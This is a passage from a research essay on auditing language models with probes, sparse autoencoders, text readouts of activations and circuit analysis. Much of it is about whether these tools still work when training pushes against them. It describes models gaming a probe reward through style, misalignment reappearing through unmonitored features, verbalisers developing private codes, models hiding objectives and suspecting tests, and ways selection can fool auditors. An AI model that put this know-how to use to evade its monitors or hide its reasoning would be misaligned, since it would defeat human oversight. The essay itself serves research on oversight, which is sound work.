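In February 2026 Nanda predicted that a developer who trains against a frozen probe could probably fit a new one afterwards. He was more worried about refitting the probe regularly during training. He thought this would make the method more effective but would also tend to make the model's representations hard to probe, because training then works against any probe the developer could fit.

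Nanda was right about frozen probes and about effectiveness, but only slight signs of the loss of readability he expected have appeared so far. The September experiments were a short test, with 50 small updates that changed only an adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model. Probes fitted from scratch after each step showed that some later layers had become harder to read, and the best new probe on Mistral fell from 0.88 to 0.84 in the version with sixteen probes. That drop is small, but nobody knows whether it would level off over thousands of updates.

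Readability can disappear in other circumstances. Training can be designed to defeat activation monitors, but readability can also be lost unintentionally. Dingeto trained models to bring their activations closer to a reconstruction of those activations, hoping to make the activations easier to explain. The models predicted text as well as before, but newly fitted probes could no longer read some of the content.

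### One probe as a selector and as a reward

The arithmetic probe that failed as a reward in Yeung and Ramaswamy's Stanford student project worked well for choosing among finished answers. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had to combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The probe read the activation at the end of the model's reasoning and had an AUROC of 0.98. Picking the attempt that the probe scored highest out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

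They then trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. The score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. For about the first 20 steps, accuracy held steady and the score rose only modestly, so a developer who tested the method briefly would have seen nothing wrong.

The gradient never passed through the probe, so the model raised its probe score by changing what it wrote. In the probe's training data, answers written in a methodical style tended to have correct arithmetic. By the end of a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every answer contained at least three of seven stylistic markers, such as "step by step" and "let me", compared with 15% of answers from the normally trained model. The correlation between this style and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03.

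Best-of-16 selection relies on the same correlation but can't destroy it, because selection doesn't change the model that generates the candidates. It can multiply the share of well-phrased wrong answers by at most 16, whereas reinforcement learning can make almost every answer a well-phrased wrong one. Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided the collapse by multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact arithmetic check, so a wrong answer could earn at most a tenth of the full reward. No such check exists for deception, and if a supplier had one, it could use the check instead of the probe.

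They also report that pushing activations along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy before this training, but afterwards raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than pushing in a random direction. They conclude that training gave the direction a causal role. The effect appeared clearly at only one of the three strengths, on about 97 problems, so it could easily be due to chance. The reward experiments cover one task and one very small model.

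### What a readable property is worth to an auditor

When training defeats a particular probe, the property it measured has mostly remained readable from the model's activations. The probe's threshold fails most easily, since a uniform shift in its scores is enough to make it wrong. Its ranking of examples survives such a shift but not a large rotation of the direction that encodes the property, and even after a rotation a newly fitted probe usually recovers the property. If the model was trained on gradients passed through a probe, a clean result from that probe should therefore count for almost nothing until the auditor has at least recalibrated it on labelled examples.

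The September experiments tested readability mainly by running the new probes on labelled text that the trained model had not written. They show that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when reading. An auditor of the sales assistant wants to know whether its activations reveal its own lie about the heater as it writes it, and the results may not carry over to that case. Wehner and Fritz did collect activations while the model wrote, but they studied toxicity, which is visible in the text without a probe. A better test would use models that still deceive after training against a probe, with labels from someone who knows the truth.

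A property can also be readable by a probe and still provide little evidence. Suppose scores follow two normal distributions with equal spread, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 10% of truthful replies. A new probe with an AUROC of 0.87 then misses 38% of deceptive replies, so a clean reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.38, which is about 1.3 bits of evidence that the reply is truthful. With an AUROC of 0.99, the probe misses about 2%, and a clean reading provides about 5.3 bits. These figures apply to single replies, not whole models.

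This evidence also loses its value if a supplier repeatedly fits a new probe after a failed audit and retrains the assistant against it, which amounts to carrying out the continuously updated method by hand. An auditor who wants independent evidence has to fit a probe after the last round of training.

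## Sparse dictionary features and text readouts of activations

A newly fitted probe can recover a signal that an old one no longer detects, but only if the auditor knows what to look for and has labelled examples of it. Sparse autoencoders and the newer tools that describe activations in prose require neither at the start. But an audit may use only a small part of their output, and both omit part of the activation.

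### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be an activation. The encoder computes a strength for every feature $k$ in the dictionary:

$$f_k = \max(0,\ e_k \cdot x + c_k)$$

The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$ and $b$ is a constant, the reconstruction is $Wf + b$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

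$$|x - Wf - b|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength and so drives nearly all strengths to zero. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could dodge the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest features. Either way, something is left over:

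$$x = Wf + b + \varepsilon$$

The encoder's formula is the same as a linear probe's, except that negative scores become zero. A single feature is therefore about as easy to evade as a single probe. If an auditor watches 20 features in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, the activation can still move in at least 4,076 dimensions without changing any of those features. If dictionary features withstand selection better than probes, it is probably because the auditor watches many at once.

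### Thousands of features, a few of them checked

Few audits would use all of the roughly 780 bits per token that a million-feature dictionary can provide. Suppose the shop's auditor picks 20 features whose labels suggest dishonesty and checks which are active. This check provides at most 20 bits per token, and about 1.6 bits on average if each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Features without a useful label add nothing to the audit.

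In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) searched a dictionary of more than 60,000 features for those behind emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. They compared a Llama model before and after it learned to give bad financial advice, and shortlisted the features whose average strength had changed most. They then tested whether intervening on each feature could cause misbehaviour in the original model and suppress it in the misaligned one, and kept 20.

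Ustaomeroglu and Qu's search relied on a model they knew to be misaligned. The shop's auditor doesn't know whether the sales assistant is misaligned and so has to rely mostly on labels. The intervention tests also mattered. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu instead picked the features that had changed most, blocking them during training reduced misalignment less.

### Where a property can go unread

Some of what an auditor wants to find may be in the remainder, $\varepsilon$. Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of some direction that the dictionary includes and that overlaps with no other. The best strength $f$ minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives

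$$f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2} \quad \text{if } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A signal weaker than $\lambda/2$ therefore stays entirely in the remainder, no matter how often it occurs. The dictionary may also omit directions that matter on very few texts.

The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can be important. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when one layer's activations are replaced with a good dictionary's reconstruction, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda broadly agreed but said that the conversion into computing power is hard to do well. Current dictionaries may do better. Bushnaq also pointed out that a dictionary could miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the prediction error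 only slightly. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary includes the feature an auditor needs.

Features can also split. A small dictionary might have one feature for withholding information, and a larger one might have separate features for withholding prices, delivery dates and safety records. An auditor who finds only the feature for withholding prices will pass the heater reply.

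Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose space heaters nearly always appear alongside fires in the dictionary's training text. Representing them with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. One feature that points halfway between them, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the combined feature. Someone may label it "space heaters", while "fire and burns" stays inactive on the texts where the auditor expects it to be active. Barez and colleagues list splitting and absorption among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed.

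A feature's label may be wrong. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to read, so language models write the labels and also score them, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that works well on one set of texts may fail on another. For example, a label based on web pages could easily omit what the feature does in a sales conversation.

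Retraining the audited model may also leave an older dictionary with no feature for something the model has newly learned. Average reconstruction quality may not reveal this gap. It stayed high through long fine-tuning in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, which suggests that the old features kept their meaning but is not evidence that they covered everything new.

### Translating activations into prose

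*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes several ways to get text out of an activation. The simplest inserts the activation into the model's processing of a prompt and has the model describe it, without extra training. Other methods train a reader on examples. *LatentQA* pairs activations with questions and answers, and activation oracles learn to answer any question about an activation. If a system prompt told the model to talk about quantum mechanics, researchers can ask the reader what the topic is and check its answer against the prompt. Researchers can train the reader only on properties they already know how to label.

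Natural language autoencoders avoid the need for labels. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. A second model instead tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each.
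2. One copy of the audited model, the verbaliser, learns to produce these summaries from the activations. Another copy, the reconstructor, learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
3. The verbaliser then writes its own descriptions of new activations. Reinforcement learning favours descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor keeps learning from them.
4. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

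They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E|x - \hat{x}|^2}{E|x - \bar{x}|^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The summaries alone give an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Text readouts therefore also leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

### What the second model adds

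A verbaliser can describe a combination of ideas that no dictionary entry covers, and it may be able to read information that linear tools miss, but it can also make false claims. The verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6, given an activation from a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's claims about general themes were right more often than its claims about details, and that claims repeated across several tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

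*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started a verbaliser with implausible claims instead of sensible summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for the standard version. In a synthetic test where the truth was known, Dingeto found that verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

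Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own readouts and found little sign of them. Paraphrasing a description, reordering it or translating it into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. But a false claim keeps its meaning when paraphrased, so the test can't rule out a code made of false claims. The researchers also expect that enough optimisation would eventually produce codes, and some early runs without the initial summaries degenerated into garbled text while their FVE rose.

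*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what an activation contains and what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can fail on particular concepts. This matters under selection pressure because the model that reads the activations usually starts as a copy of the audited model. If retraining has taught the sales assistant never to mention fires, a reader copied from it might also be less likely to mention them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a verbaliser might report honestly even when the model it reads would not, because it is rewarded for describing the activation fully, but they haven't shown this for a model that deceives strategically.

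Compute also limits coverage. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a long transcript is impractical. To measure how often Opus 4.6 suspected a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens per transcript. If only 1% of a reply's tokens revealed the suspicion, a sample of that size would miss it about 60% of the time. On one test, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the readouts showed less suspicion than the model stated openly in its written reasoning. Even the readouts of tokens right next to the written suspicion showed no sign of it.

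The method still found suspicion of being tested that the model never wrote down. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the replies never mentioned a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

Lindsey said in December 2026 that Anthropic runs production monitors partly built on such tools, but that its interpretability team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. That seems about right, because the tools often identify the correct theme but get the details wrong.

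### Audits of models with hidden objectives

To test auditing methods, Marks and colleagues created a model with a hidden objective in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. It was trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal doing so. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model knowingly exploits errors in reward models.

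In earlier work on this model, auditors depended heavily on access to its training data. Bricken and colleagues gave AI agents a sparse dictionary for auditing the model. The agents succeeded when the dictionary's training text included the invented documents and failed when it didn't, so the dictionary may have served mainly as a way to search for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a dictionary and a text readout on generic text only. Agents with the readout could identify the hidden objective without seeing any of the model's training data. The dictionary didn't reliably help in any set-up. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so an agent could notice the odd habit but miss the reason for it. The readout had an advantage because its verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had in effect already been trained on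 that model's documents. The readout's success also depended on the layer it was trained on. One trained two thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the individual biases but never reward models.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test closer to the supplier's situation, in which the model changes after the verbaliser is finished. The test applied existing verbalisers to twelve models that had since learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. Some of these may be guesses from the hints, since a verbaliser can infer more than the activation contains.

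In both cases, training put pressure on what the model said, and signals that nobody had targeted remained readable inside it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports something similar in a model that was fine-tuned on vulnerable code and then realigned with good health advice. Realignment weakened a "toxic persona" feature but did not return its activity to the original level. The leftover activity could be a harmless trace or a fault that the standard questions no longer bring out, so an auditor could treat it as a reason to test further.

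### Planted faults and natural ones

Most auditing benchmarks use planted faults, but *Would this change your answer?* tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

An AI agent had to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. It could make up to five requests per question to activation oracles, text readouts or a dictionary. Each dictionary request returned labels for the 15 strongest features at each of up to 32 tokens, so the agent could read up to 2,400 labels per question. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone, and this held for predictors from three model families. The tools' output often mentioned both the cause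 and the behaviour, but the text readouts explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the changes that altered behaviour.

This is a fairly hard test of explanation, while an auditor often only has to notice that the assistant is hiding something, which a transcript may not show. But the shop's supplier also needs to know the cause to repair the assistant, and on this evidence, current tools would add little to what it could learn from reading the assistant's conversations carefully.

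Even among planted faults, the training method matters. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined collections of models that other researchers had built to test interpretability tools. They took 80 small models that followed a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car, and retrained each from the same starting point with DPO instead of ordinary fine-tuning on examples. The originals had kept only 86% of the base model's score for chat quality, and their written reasoning looked much less natural. The more a model's general abilities improved under the new method, the more the logit lens improved at recovering the rule. (The logit lens passes an activation straight to the final step that predicts words.)

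Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the logit lens again worked better on those that had stayed closer to the base model, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and the models' general knowledge. But narrow fine-tuning can also leave an obvious trace in the activations, which makes a planted fault unrealistically easy to find.

This training changed how often the logit lens worked, even though none of it was aimed at the tool. Suppose a tool finds the fault in 60% of the unsafe models made one way and 30% of those made another, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then provides 1.3 bits of evidence of safety for the first group and 0.5 for the second. An auditor who measured the miss rate on planted models and applied it to the sales assistant could be wrong by that much even before any selection. Wang and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues and a later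 benchmark, AuditBench, reported only how reliably their models showed the planted behaviour.

### Training against dictionary features

After finding their 20 features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained against them. They fine-tuned the original Llama model on bad financial advice again, this time with a penalty whenever one of the features moved further in the misaligned direction than in a frozen copy of the original. For features that misalignment strengthens, the loss was

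$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \mu \, E\left[\sum_k \max(0,\ f_k - f_k^{\text{original}})^2\right]$$

and the penalty ran the other way for features that it weakens.

Without the penalty, 40% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with $\mu = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% with $\mu = 100{,}000$, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalised one reduced misalignment by a similar amount with almost no loss of coherence. Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment in models trained on other kinds of bad advice. Across six subjects, an intermediate penalty reduced misalignment by 93% on average, and the models still learned to give the narrow bad advice in their training data.

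These results come from a single pass through the training data. When training continued, the misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers didn't prevent this. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalised layer during generation removed the misalignment, so the cause lay at that layer or before it. A new search of the same dictionary found other features that could steer the misbehaviour, and penalising these along with the original 20 kept misalignment lower. Ustaomeroglu and Qu conclude that the misalignment had returned through representations other than the original 20 features.

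Pressure on the features mostly prevented the fault at first, but increasingly concealed it as training continued. An auditor who kept monitoring the original 20 features would probably have seen little wrong. The new search revealed what the old list missed, much as a newly fitted probe does, but it again required a model that researchers already knew to be misaligned. The training data also continued to encourage bad advice. Retraining the sales assistant on honest warnings would not do that, although rewarding it for sales might.

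The experiment can't show whether 20 features are more durable than a probe, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their method with four others, including a KL penalty and steering the finished model, but not with a probe penalty during training. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) compares monitors built on dictionary features with ordinary probes, but it tests both against activations optimised to evade detection, not under prolonged retraining. There seems to be no published comparison of dictionary features and probes under equal training pressure.

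Such a comparison could train each model on the same bad financial advice and penalise one probe, 20 probes or 20 features, with the penalties adjusted so that each model learns the advice equally well. If 20 probes stayed informative as long as 20 features, the number of directions would matter more than the dictionary.

Text readouts take a lot of compute, which makes them harder to include and impractical to run on every token of a large training run. The closest experiment is probably Dingeto's attempt to make activations easier to explain, but it provides no estimate of how quickly a model would learn to hide a fault from a text readout.

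## Circuit-level explanations

A circuit-level explanation is a claim about how the sales assistant uses its information about the heater's fires, not just whether it has that information. Researchers test such claims by intervening on the model's internals, which in principle makes it harder for the assistant to pass an audit by suppressing a signal while still concealing the fires.

### Finding a circuit

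Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small identifies who receives something. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They measured the model's preference by its logit difference, which here is its raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The average over many such sentences was 3.56.

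Wang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one token to another, and GPT-2 small has 144. Working backwards from the output, they replaced each head's direct contribution with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They found three "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the output. They next searched for the heads that influence the name movers, then for the heads that influence those. The final circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name.

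### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the proposed circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit difference when only the circuit works normally and every head outside it gives its average output on sentences with three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues use three measures:

- **Faithfulness** requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small, so the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
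- **Completeness** requires $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ to be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Circuit and model must still agree after the same parts have gone from both.
- **Minimality** requires that every component $v$ matters in some situation. For each one there must be a set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Suppose the sales assistant has two routes, A and B, and either one is enough to make it call the heater safe. It also has a component D that plays no part. Let $F$ be 1 if the assistant calls the heater safe and 0 if it doesn't.

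| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A, B and D | 0 | 0 | No |

A circuit containing only route A is a perfectly faithful explanation, but it wrongly predicts that the assistant will stop calling the heater safe if the supplier removes A. Only the completeness test shows that the assistant would still call it safe through route B.

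The GPT-2 circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's performance. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads, but searching for the worst subsets turned up gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the entire effect. Retraining is also a kind of search, so the worst case is probably a better guide to what selection could exploit than the random samples are.

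A circuit can also be unfaithful by performing better than the full model. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a set of 189 heads did this, presumably because it left out components that work against the right answer. In the sales assistant, the omitted components might be the ones that favour honesty. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, so any circuit is a compromise between small size and faithfulness.

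### Why a circuit might withstand selection

Suppose the auditor has traced the heater reply to a step that withholds the log entry, and the supplier retrains the assistant until that step is inactive. If the step was the only cause of the false answer, the retraining changes the answer and so fixes the fault. If the assistant still recommends the heater, something else must be producing that answer. The old circuit no longer reproduces it, so a new faithfulness test would fail and the auditor would know to look for another route. A probe's score does not predict the answer, so it can't be checked this way and is more exposed to causal Goodhart.

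The protection comes from repeating the test on the retrained model. An auditor who only checks whether the old step stays inactive is using that step as a probe, and training can evade it as it can other probes. The auditor also needs a prompt on which the assistant lies, and a strict pass mark. If the auditor accepts a circuit that reproduces 87% of a behaviour, a fault can remain in the other 13%.

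### Many circuits for one behaviour

The argument also assumes that the tests lead to one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number but didn't bring it down to one.

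These circuits only had to match the output when run alone, so a completeness test might have eliminated many of them. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that several explanations are acceptable if each one predicts and controls the behaviour. That may be enough for engineering, but an auditor needs the explanations to be consistent about the unsafe property. If one valid circuit contains a withholding step and another doesn't, the audit is inconclusive.

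Evidence from real language models is more reassuring. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a word from earlier in a sequence, using five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and varying how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, even when extracted again with equally common words. But circuits found on rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. The differences seem to have come mostly from the extraction method, which has to choose among interchangeable connections.

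A supplier can't show that retraining repaired an assistant just by presenting a different circuit diagram. The auditor would first need to know how much diagrams vary between extractions from the same model.

### Backup components

Routes like A and B occur in practice. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The team identified eight of these backup heads.

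*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) proves that a completely dormant backup component can look identical to an irrelevant one as long as the main route is working. To find backups, the method measures how much disabling a component changes the output, first with the main route intact and then with it disabled. A backup has a larger effect in the second measurement. On GPT-2 small, this increase identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. Adding the heads selected this way to an incomplete circuit cut its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24.

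Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that these components are dormant at all. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of the main signal gradually, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and found that another component's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If "own" is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 in the normal model, opposing the answer, and +0.5 once the main signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative.

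If this account is right, auditors could find many compensating components without disabling anything. Gong and colleagues' score could miss some of these components because it compares the size of an effect and ignores its sign. A component that goes from −0.5 to +0.5 would show no growth. Both mechanisms may be at work. According to *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the larger GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 logits of the drop caused by disabling ten heads. About half of that recovery came from increased contributions elsewhere, and the rest came from heads that stopped opposing the answer and from the rescaling of activations before the output.

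In an audit, either mechanism undermines the first half of the argument for circuits. Training can suppress the withholding step without changing the answer, because other components compensate. The second half still holds only if the auditor searches for a circuit again and tests the new one for completeness.

### Patches that open a dormant path

An intervention can also suggest a cause that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The first number has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

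If we run the network on 1 and patch in the activation from a run on 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes 5, as if this direction carried the input, but only because the patch took a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote part of it into the second, which the network never uses in an unpatched run.

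A similar effect appeared in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction in a layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the layer's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, since its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and say that good explanations would also fail the check. In the small network, the third hidden number carries the input, yet they calculate that patching it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 once the disconnected part has been removed. But their calculation leaves the remaining direction shorter than one unit, while Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a unit vector.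 Rescaling the direction to unit length gives an output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 under the corrected check, so the check can't distinguish the two in this network, which partly supports the reply's conclusion. Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't reverse the answer on its own, since several components usually contribute.

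A successful patch shows that a direction can change the answer without showing that the model normally uses it. An auditor who finds a direction that makes the assistant mention the fires might wrongly conclude that the concealment happens there. Comparing the result with a patch of the whole component is an easy precaution against this mistake.

### From a few prompts to attribution graphs

Researchers find most circuits on a narrow set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates. Their circuit still helped them predict a failure on other sentences. GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23% of the time when an extra sentence repeated "Mary" as well, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John". But they didn't fully understand how the model processed the new sentences. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit found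 on sentences about two people had a faithfulness score of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. The first score was already poor, though, and some circuits scored better on a new kind of sentence than on the kind used to find them.

Attribution graphs cover a wider range of behaviour by tracing one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) train a dictionary of features to imitate the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. They replace the layers with these features and add error terms to correct the remaining difference on the chosen prompt. They then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next word.

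*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then features for saying "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They don't estimate what percentage of the whole computation the graphs capture. For a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a version with features substituted and no error terms predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of a test set that excluded very easy predictions. They also report that pruning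 a graph typically removes nine tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it explains, but can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. That could be the main question about the heater reply, because the assistant may have lied by never attending to the log entry. All these figures date from March 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight model even then, so they may not apply to current frontier models.

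When only a quarter of graphs are readable, the strength of a clean result depends on how the auditor treats the rest. Suppose a readable graph of a lie reveals the concealment 90% of the time, and a graph of a truthful reply never appears to show concealment. If the auditor counts unreadable graphs as clean, 77.5% of lies pass, and a clean result provides 0.37 bits of evidence that the reply is truthful. If the auditor counts only readable graphs, a clean result provides 3.3 bits, but three quarters of replies get no verdict. Counting unreadable graphs as clean would also let selection favour models that are hard to read.

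### The auditor's choice among explanations

So far the supplier has selected among models, but an auditor can also select among explanations of a single model. Suppose each valid circuit for an unsafe assistant has a 10% chance of leaving out the withholding step. An auditor who extracts one circuit misses the fault 10% of the time. If the auditor extracts 20 independent circuits and reports only the most reassuring one, that rises to 88%, since $1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$. If every safe assistant passes, this selection lowers the likelihood ratio of a clean result from 10 to 1.14, even though the assistant is the same.

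This can happen even when the auditor is honest. There are many reasonable ways to disable a component, measure the output, set the pruning threshold and choose the prompts, and an auditor who expects a safe model may stop at the first diagram that makes sense. These choices can have large effects. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only those the method had selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one network's mechanism. A third study found both partly right but not comparable, because their methods differed.

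Combining several extractions would help, but the best rule for combining them depends on the purpose. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which is sensible for finding a stable mechanism but could hide a redundant fault in an audit. If half the runs find only route A and the other half find only route B, neither route appears in a majority. An auditor looking for concealment should therefore investigate every route that appears in any valid circuit, even though this will produce more false alarms.

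### Fixing the choices in advance

Some researchers already fix parts of their analysis before they see the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose their pruning threshold on a separate control set, then used it for every condition. Ahmad and colleagues listed their candidate components from the weights alone, and fixed their straight lines before testing them at new signal strengths. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions. But they chose which case studies to present because the method had worked on them, and they say this makes the examples a biased sample.

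*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* replaces the search through subsets with formal statistical tests of a circuit the researcher has already specified. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines, such as checking that each method finds nothing in a random model, testing on random samples of data, and reporting negative results. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

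Before seeing the sales assistant's model, an auditor could record which prompts and thresholds to use, how to disable components, how many extractions to run and how to treat unreadable graphs. If the supplier knows these details, it can train the model towards them, so the auditor might deposit the plan with a third party until the audit is over.

### Retraining against a circuit

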